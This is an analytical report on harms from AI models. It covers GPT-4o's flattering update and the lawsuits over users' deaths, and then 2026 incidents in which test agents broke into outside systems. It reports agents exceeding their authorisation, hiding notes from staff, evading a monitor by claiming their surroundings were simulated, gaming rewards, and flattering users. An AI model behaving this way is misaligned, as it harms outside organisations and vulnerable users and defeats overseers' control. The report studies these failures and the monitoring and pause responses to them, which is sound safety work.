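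Developers can reduce the privacy risk by letting approved researchers run analyses on the company's own systems and take away only the totals. This takes staff time, and the company could still favor friendly researchers or block awkward questions. Detailed figures can also help competitors, and details of misuse can help attackers. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, so an independent funder should ideally choose the researchers and the questions.

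A survey of the general public is the best available source on harms from models that people run privately, because it does not depend on any developer's records. It would need to be large, because if 1% of adults used such models and 1% of those users had suffered a serious harm, a survey of 100,000 adults would find only about ten cases.

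## GPT-4o and harm to users' mental health, 2024 to 2026

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI found the fault within three days and quickly withdrew the update. Families and former users allege that GPT-4o also drew people into dependence, delusion and suicide over months of conversation. OpenAI may have missed this problem for more than a year, and the first lawsuit over a death came 15 months after the model's launch.

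| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | 0 |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, dies by suicide | 333 |
| 24 April 2025 | The flattering update starts to reach users | 346 |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts the rollback | 350 |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | 470 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI announces new mental-health tests for future models | 532 |
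| 6 November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs sue | 542 |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 641 |

According to PolitiFact, Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it. He died about seven months later. His parents sued 137 days after his death, and OpenAI announced the new tests 62 days after the suit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported that the company said in early September 2025 that it had already been working on the problem, so the 62 days do not measure how fast it reacted.

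Raine died 13 days before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so the update did not contribute to his death. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it only returned users to an earlier version of the same model.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a bad release. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

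The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the reward, the candid reply gets 0.725 and the flattering one 0.6, so training favours candour. If another change raises the share to a half, the scores become 0.65 and 0.70 and training favours flattery, even though a team that tested either change alone would have seen no problem.

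In OpenAI's review of the combined model, automated tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

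OpenAI considered withholding a GPT-4o update with good test results because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval whether or not its advice is good. The automated tests did not have this flaw, but none of them measured sycophancy, so the testers' unease was the only evidence of it.

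OpenAI could have quickly turned that unease into a measurement. Suppose staff had written prompts in which a user says something false or plans something rash, and the old version endorsed the user 20% of the time and the new one 35%. Running about 135 prompts through each version would have given an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This would have taken a few days, and a short delay would have sacrificed little because OpenAI considered the update fairly subtle.

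After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch. It committed to stopping launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases, and notes on known limitations even for small updates. These are sensible responses, and the company did later hold back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over its behaviour. But OpenAI did not say how much unease, or from how many testers, would stop a launch, so an executive who wanted to ship could follow the new process and still make the same decision.

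### Why flattery showed in three days

The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

GPT‑4o's flattery was easy to notice because it was visible in a single reply. Anyone who was praised for a terrible idea could post the exchange. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The change reached them within two days, and both they and the company could compare the new replies with those of the week before.

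Dependence and delusion start at a different time in each person, so complaints do not rise sharply on any one day. A comforting reply that is kind on the first evening may be harmful after two hundred evenings, when such replies have helped to replace the user's friends. The worst outcomes also happen outside the chat, and a family may learn of the conversations only by looking through the user's phone afterwards.

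Some of the delay was avoidable, however, because a company can check in an afternoon whether its model tells lonely users that nobody else understands them, even if the resulting harm takes a year to appear. PolitiFact notes that before Raine's death, OpenAI had reported that users might form social relationships with GPT-4o and need less human contact. OpenAI had therefore identified the possible harm but had no test for it that could stop a release. Its account of the April update said that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the deployment process. OpenAI announced a standard test for emotional reliance 178 days after publishing that account.

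The quick rollback also means that little is known about the update's lasting effects. Users had the flattering version for about five days, too short for a slow harm to develop in most of them. If someone made a rash decision on its advice, the consequences might have appeared months later, and people might not have connected them to the update.

### What the lawsuits allege

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the Raines' case the first of its kind against OpenAI. The parents allege that ChatGPT cut their son off from the people close to him and coached him towards suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that two legal groups filed seven more suits in November on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The five people who died in these first eight cases were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old, according to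 The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

The plaintiffs mainly blame the product's design. Their petition, published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery, prompts to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability. They allege that these features together fostered dependence and displaced human relationships, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings. The Volokh Conspiracy cautions that the petition is a partisan document.

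Another case involves harm to someone other than the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT supported his belief that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The complaint also describes his 2018 divorce and struggle with alcohol.

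GPT-4o alone does not explain at least one later case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, 68 days after the model left ChatGPT. According to his family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years and began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January 2026. The family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. If this is right, the danger persisted after both GPT-4o's removal and OpenAI's October 2025 changes, and it developed in about three months, compared with seven in Raine's case.

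### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

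OpenAI also argues that Raine broke its terms, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that his "misuse" at least contributed to the harm, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. The company says the lawsuit quotes his chats selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that OpenAI's attempt to shift liability was disingenuous.

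Both descriptions of the transcripts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and undermine that advice in other replies. The number of referrals would be more informative if OpenAI also gave the number of harmful replies and showed whether the referrals or the harmful replies came last, but outsiders cannot check either while the full record is sealed. The argument about terms of use is weaker on safety grounds, whatever its legal merit. A company that knows some of its users are suicidal can expect them to mention it, and a rule against doing so does not protect them.

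### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court brought twelve California cases into one proceeding and paused them until a judge could take charge. OpenAI had supported the move, but Raine's father and the bank representing Adams's estate had opposed it. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss the separate suit by Soelberg's estate just because the state case was under way. On 4 August, 343 days after the Raines sued, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge in the coordinated proceeding had appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

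Lawsuits over ChatGPT continued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered a mother's suit over her daughter's death in June. Florida sued OpenAI the same month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight more states sued on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

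By early December 2026 no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the San Francisco families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. A developer that waited for a verdict before changing its release standard would still be waiting more than two and a half years after GPT-4o's launch.

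### The figures and tests of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. PolitiFact calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two figures mean about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

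These are counts of people in distress, whatever the cause, and any product with 800 million users will have many such people. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can alter the numbers considerably because such conversations are so rare.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the work, for instance by writing ideal replies and rating the models' responses. The company then retrained GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It used automated graders to test the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians separately compared the new version with GPT-4o.

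| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that met OpenAI's standard, old GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that met OpenAI's standard, new GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated reduction in failures in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The gains are large, and the clinicians' ratings partly confirm them. The clinicians found a more modest improvement, with the new model giving about 40 to 50 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, but their ratings cannot be compared directly with the automated scores because the two have different starting points. OpenAI also used the same definitions of a good reply to train the new model and to grade it, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's skill at meeting those definitions.

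The clinicians also disagreed fairly often. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, while two people guessing at random would agree on 50% if half the replies were undesirable. A score of 92% therefore means that the model's replies usually comply with OpenAI's definitions, but that experienced clinicians would dispute some of the compliant replies.

None of these scores measures what happened to users. A reply can meet the standard and leave someone no safer, and OpenAI's tests do not include checking whether people later sought help. The scores also cannot show how many bad replies remain in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations. OpenAI published the 65% reduction without the starting rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning got a bad reply each week before the reduction, 42,000 would still get one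 afterwards, whereas a starting rate of 1% would leave 4,200.

Small failure rates also add up for the people who talk to a chatbot most. If a model responds well in 99% of a distressed person's conversations and its failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 conversations goes wrong is 63%. A score averaged over conversations does not show this cumulative risk. OpenAI built a set of long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. In early 2026, OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which would more closely match the pattern in the lawsuits.

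OpenAI's most lasting change was to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm to its standard safety tests for future releases. It already tested its models on suicide and self-harm. Developers should use what they learn from deployed models to update their release standards in this way, but OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what score would stop a release.

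A year later, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, Oregon's complaint cites the nonprofit's finding that the chatbot offered no help in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. Safety scores depend heavily on who writes the test, and OpenAI's 91% came from different prompts and standards, so comparing the two results does not show that the model got worse.

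### Retiring the model

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but soon brought it back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that users had pushed back hard and some had grown attached to the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second removal, which took effect on 13 February. It said that newer models had the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

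A 0.1% share of 800 million people is 800,000 people. They had made an effort to keep using GPT-4o after the default changed, so if it fostered dependence, the people most affected were probably over-represented among them. The average user's experience would therefore be weak evidence about theirs.

The two withdrawals show how a rollback becomes harder with time. OpenAI removed the April update within a day or so, when people had used it for less than a week and many disliked it. Its first attempt to remove the whole model, after 15 months, failed because some users had built habits and attachments around it. The protests are evidence of attachment but do not prove injury, since people also complain when a company discontinues software they like. But a company that waits for proof of dependence will have more users who cannot easily give the product up.

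Even the second removal was partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the company's API, so other companies could keep building chatbots with it. The announcement attributed the retirement to low use and better replacements and did not mention the lawsuits.

### Causation in a single death

A transcript can show what ChatGPT wrote, when, and how the user answered. Proving that ChatGPT caused a death would also require knowing what the person would have done without those replies. Replaying the conversation through a safer model shows what that model would have written, but not how the person would have responded.

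Transcripts are more informative when they show whether a plan existed before the chatbot discussed it, or whether the person dropped an intention to seek help after the chatbot advised against it. Raine's parents allege that he wanted someone to notice his preparations and stop him, and that ChatGPT discouraged this. If the full record supports them, a different reply at a specific moment might have brought his family in, though this would not prove that they would have saved him.

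OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors is relevant but does not settle whether the chatbot contributed to a death. Someone who was already suicidal may have died regardless, but may also have been among the people a bad reply could harm most. Suppose each person in a group has a 2% risk of suicide over a year, and a chatbot raises it to 3%. A third of the deaths would then be due to the chatbot, though any given person who died would more likely than not have died without it. A developer should care about that third even if no family could prove that the chatbot caused their relative's death.

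Heavy use is ambiguous evidence that a chatbot caused harm. People may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are becoming ill, because the chatbot is making them ill, or because the illness and the heavy use worsen each other. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using records that begin when a person is already in crisis.

### The base-rate problem

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate and the product had no effect on them, about 72,000 would die each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. The fact that someone used the chatbot shortly before dying by suicide is therefore not evidence that it contributed to the death, and any such evidence has to come from the content of the conversations.

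If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, from 9.00 to 9.09 per 100,000, another 720 people would die each year. This increase would be hard to detect because nobody knows the expected number of deaths to within 1%. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and income, many countries record suicides poorly, and rates change for other reasons. If the expected number were known exactly, the extra deaths would stand out, because chance alone makes a yearly total of 72,000 vary by about 270 in either direction. If the chatbot instead prevented 720 deaths a year by persuading people to get help, that would be just as hard to detect.

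A direct comparison of users with similar non-users would need a very large number of people. The table shows how many a one-year study would need for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

| True rise in the suicide rate | Extra deaths a year among 800 million users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 1.75 billion |
| 10% | 7,200 | 18 million |
| 50% | 36,000 | 870,000 |
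| 100% | 72,000 | 260,000 |

Population statistics can therefore rule out only very large effects. If ChatGPT doubled its users' risk, the extra deaths would increase the world total by about a tenth, which should eventually be visible in national figures. But a product could cause hundreds or thousands of deaths a year without changing those figures detectably.

Nobody collects daily worldwide figures that could show whether suicides among users rose by 10% during the April 2025 update. The update otherwise resembled a natural experiment, because OpenAI changed the model for everyone and changed it back within days. With 500 million weekly users, about 490 would have died by suicide in any four days anyway, so a 10% rise would have meant 49 more deaths, only about twice the usual random variation.

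A company could learn more by studying people at higher risk. Suppose that 5% of users who show signs of suicidal planning harm themselves within a year. If OpenAI had two versions of its safeguards and good reason to think both acceptable, it could randomly assign consenting users to one or the other and follow them for a year. It would need about 31,000 people in each group to detect a difference between 5% and 5.5%. The study would be large and ethically delicate, but OpenAI estimates that over a million users show these signs every week.

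### Trials and surveys

Researchers have mostly studied outcomes that are more common than suicide, such as loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

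Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a small daily minimum, so that last result is not a randomised comparison, and lonely people may talk to it more. The differences between the assigned groups were small and mixed. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it is worse than not using it. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 981 participants suffered a severe injury, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as 1 in 327.

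A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combined a survey of more than 4,000 users with automated analysis of conversations. Phang, Lampe and colleagues found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use. Harm concentrated in this way is easy to miss in an average. If 1% of users dropped 10 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale and nobody else changed, the average would fall by a tenth of a point.

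The experimental evidence about flattery itself is better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received flattering advice felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the model again. OpenAI suspected this mechanism in its April update, though the experiments measured people's intentions shortly after the conversation, not what they did later.

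Chatbots can also help people with mental illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, participants given Therabot had improved more than those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result is a poor guide to the effects of an unsupervised general chatbot. But it is evidence against the idea that emotional conversation with a machine is harmful in itself, and so a chatbot that refuses all such conversation could also leave people worse off.

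Surveys cover many more people, but it is hard to establish from them whether AI use or depression came first. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis and colleagues surveyed nearly 21,000 people and found that daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They surveyed each person only once, so depression may have led to the AI use. Repeated surveys of the same people could help show which came first, if they lasted long enough. Raine had used ChatGPT for about seven months when he died, while the longest follow-up in any of these trials was eight weeks.

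## Responding to agent incidents found weeks or months later

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. A typical break-in was over within a day or two, whereas the injuries alleged against GPT-4o built up slowly. Anthropic had a full record of each of its agents' break-ins, but those records went unread for months.

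### The incidents of 2026

The dates for OpenAI, Google and Meta come from a KTVU list, and a dash marks a date missing from it. Anthropic published its own dates.

| Developer | Systems entered | Happened | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside organisations | January | August, in old records | September |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July, in old records | 30 July |
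| Google | Three companies | May | – | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | About 14 July, by Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Meta | One company | – | – | 5 August |

The longest delay between a break-in and its disclosure was about eight months. Google took about four months and disclosed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. OpenAI's case came out fastest because the victim noticed the intrusion, which OpenAI then traced to its own models. But *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had been leaving one another notes for months without the staff's knowledge, and that they had entered four services besides Hugging Face.

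The table is probably incomplete. OpenAI disclosed in September that its models had also entered Australian government systems in June. California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Searching old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search for similar cases that Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents involving six runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing,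 and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, and a sample can easily miss all six. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

The July search also missed the January incident. Anthropic found it in August, in a batch of records it had overlooked, while assembling records for METR to examine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

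That result is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how good the search was. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four known ones 1 time in 16. A search for break-ins can also miss other kinds of failure, such as the false murder tip that Anthropic discovered on 28 September.

All the incidents in the table happened during tests. Anthropic had run its models without the cybersecurity safeguards used in its public versions, to measure what the models could do. It later found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI likewise believes its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The damage came from the tests that developers run to decide whether a model is safe to release, so the release standard has to cover those tests too.

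### Seven possible responses

A developer that learns of an old failure can respond in seven main ways, and it will usually combine several.

| Response | Works best when | Speed | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the fault or add a safeguard | The cause is known and narrow | Hours to several weeks | Some legitimate tasks slow down or stop |
| Restrict access | The danger depends on who uses the model, or with which tools | Immediate for a hosted model | Some people lose useful features |
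| Roll back | The previous version lacks the fault | About a day for GPT-4o | Recent improvements disappear |
| Withdraw the model | No version is safe enough | 15 days' notice for GPT-4o | People lose a product they may rely on |
| Hold the next release | The successor has the fault | Immediate | People wait for a better model |
| Pause training or testing | The harm arises inside the company | Seconds to hours | None at first, but later models arrive late |
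| Disclose | Others may have suffered or caused the same harm | Days | None directly |

A patch disturbs users least, but it may not work if the developer has misjudged the cause. Replaying the incident is a good way to test it. When Anthropic did this, its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the misbehaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it treated as true Claude Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

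Anthropic's incidents involved four different models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Rolling back would have achieved little because the previous version was not safe either. Rollbacks can work better during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, staff noticed a model learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Because they noticed early, they lost only three days of training. They resumed from an earlier copy and changed the tasks that had taught the model this behavior.

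Disclosure can protect people the developer has never heard of. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days, and the organisations affected by those incidents could not secure their systems until someone told them about the intrusion. Anthropic informed its testing partner and contacted these organisations three days after finding the incidents, and told the public three days later.

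But a quick explanation may be wrong. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It admitted it should not have made such strong claims so early. A developer can avoid this by immediately publishing what happened and explaining why it happened in a later report.

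### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models on its research machines from running code or using tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let each resume once it met stricter requirements, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

On 7 August, OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the July break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements.

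On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini reported that the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold longer.

The pause had little effect on existing users because work on OpenAI's products continued, but the company bore a greater burden. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable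 standards.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and contacted a public chatbot. The August work had left a gap in the network restrictions, but the new monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

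NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported that the automatic shutdown failed and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule covered this alert, staff missed the deadline by two hours.

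The rule is sensible because stopping a training run costs little compared with a break-in. If a pause costs $50,000 and an unstopped break-in does $5 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 1%, so staff should not need to be sure that a break-in is real before they pause.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Even if staff had then taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents over 27 hours before the break-in. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in November OpenAI described a control that halts research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This control shortens the last step, but somebody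 still has to recognise the problem and give the order.

The September incident led to a second, broader pause. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

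The reason for this pause was unusually clear. OpenAI's safety case for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, so the safety case no longer held. In April 2025, by contrast, a few testers felt uneasy about an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but OpenAI had no written condition to judge their unease against. Developers could write down such conditions for slow harms too, such as the highest rate of dependence at which they would still consider a release justified.

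### Astra and the withheld GPT-6.1

Before releasing Astra, which turned out to reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI changed its release tests to reflect the July break-in. In one new test, it gave models extremely hard security tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests when its public safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

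OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with several restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also added monitoring that automatically stops activity the user may not have authorised. It warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the action and let the task continue, but in software that uses the API, the task stops. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive for business customers, since nobody may be watching when their agent halts.

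On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would withhold the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, largely because it did not stay reliably within what users had authorised. The decision involved a trade-off, because an agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that keeps trying may do things nobody permitted. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness" than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

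A company could weigh this by comparing the value of the extra work with the damage from the extra oversteps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in every 1,000 tasks the new model finishes 50 more than the old one but exceeds its authorisation two more times. If a finished task is worth $20, the extra work is worth $1,000, so the new model is an improvement only if the average overstep does less than $500 of damage. An unwanted edit to a document might cost a few dollars to undo, but a break-in at another company could cost millions, so a few severe cases would account for most of the damage. The damage also often falls on someone other than the user who gains from the finished tasks.

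Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra suited this fault because users kept GPT-6 Astra and lost only an improvement. OpenAI released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also shows that a finding from an incident can enter the release standard within about two months. In July OpenAI learned what its agents might do without permission, and in September it blocked a release because the model failed to respect permission. But OpenAI did not publish the score GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard to GPT-6.2 Astra.

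### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments without live internet access. Once staff start using a model, it may have access to the internet and the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure. Isolation can no longer provide most of the protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. After external release, OpenAI must also deal with misuse by a very large number of people.

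The release standard now also covers internal use, as the incidents required. A model that ignores its limits during research should fail a review before it gets access to the company's own systems, long before any public release. OpenAI had already argued in September that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

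The process is better suited to sudden failures, which monitoring can catch within a stage, than to slow ones. To address slow harms, OpenAI would need to review the model again some months after external deployment and be able to move it back a stage.

### Anthropic's first response

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching for incidents and before it had confirmed any. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed its evaluations and most of the training, with a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

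The break-ins had happened in environments built by an outside company, so fixing Anthropic's own systems was not enough. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of rules. Testers should check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, state which systems the model may access, and watch the model while it works. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution where it should not. These checks do not burden users, and they address the cause of the incidents.

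Anthropic had tried to deal with one likely cause, flawed reinforcement learning tasks, earlier in the year. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including some tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It suspects that this work prevented worse incidents and that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones that happened. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. The model attacked simulated outside systems in pursuit of high scores, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

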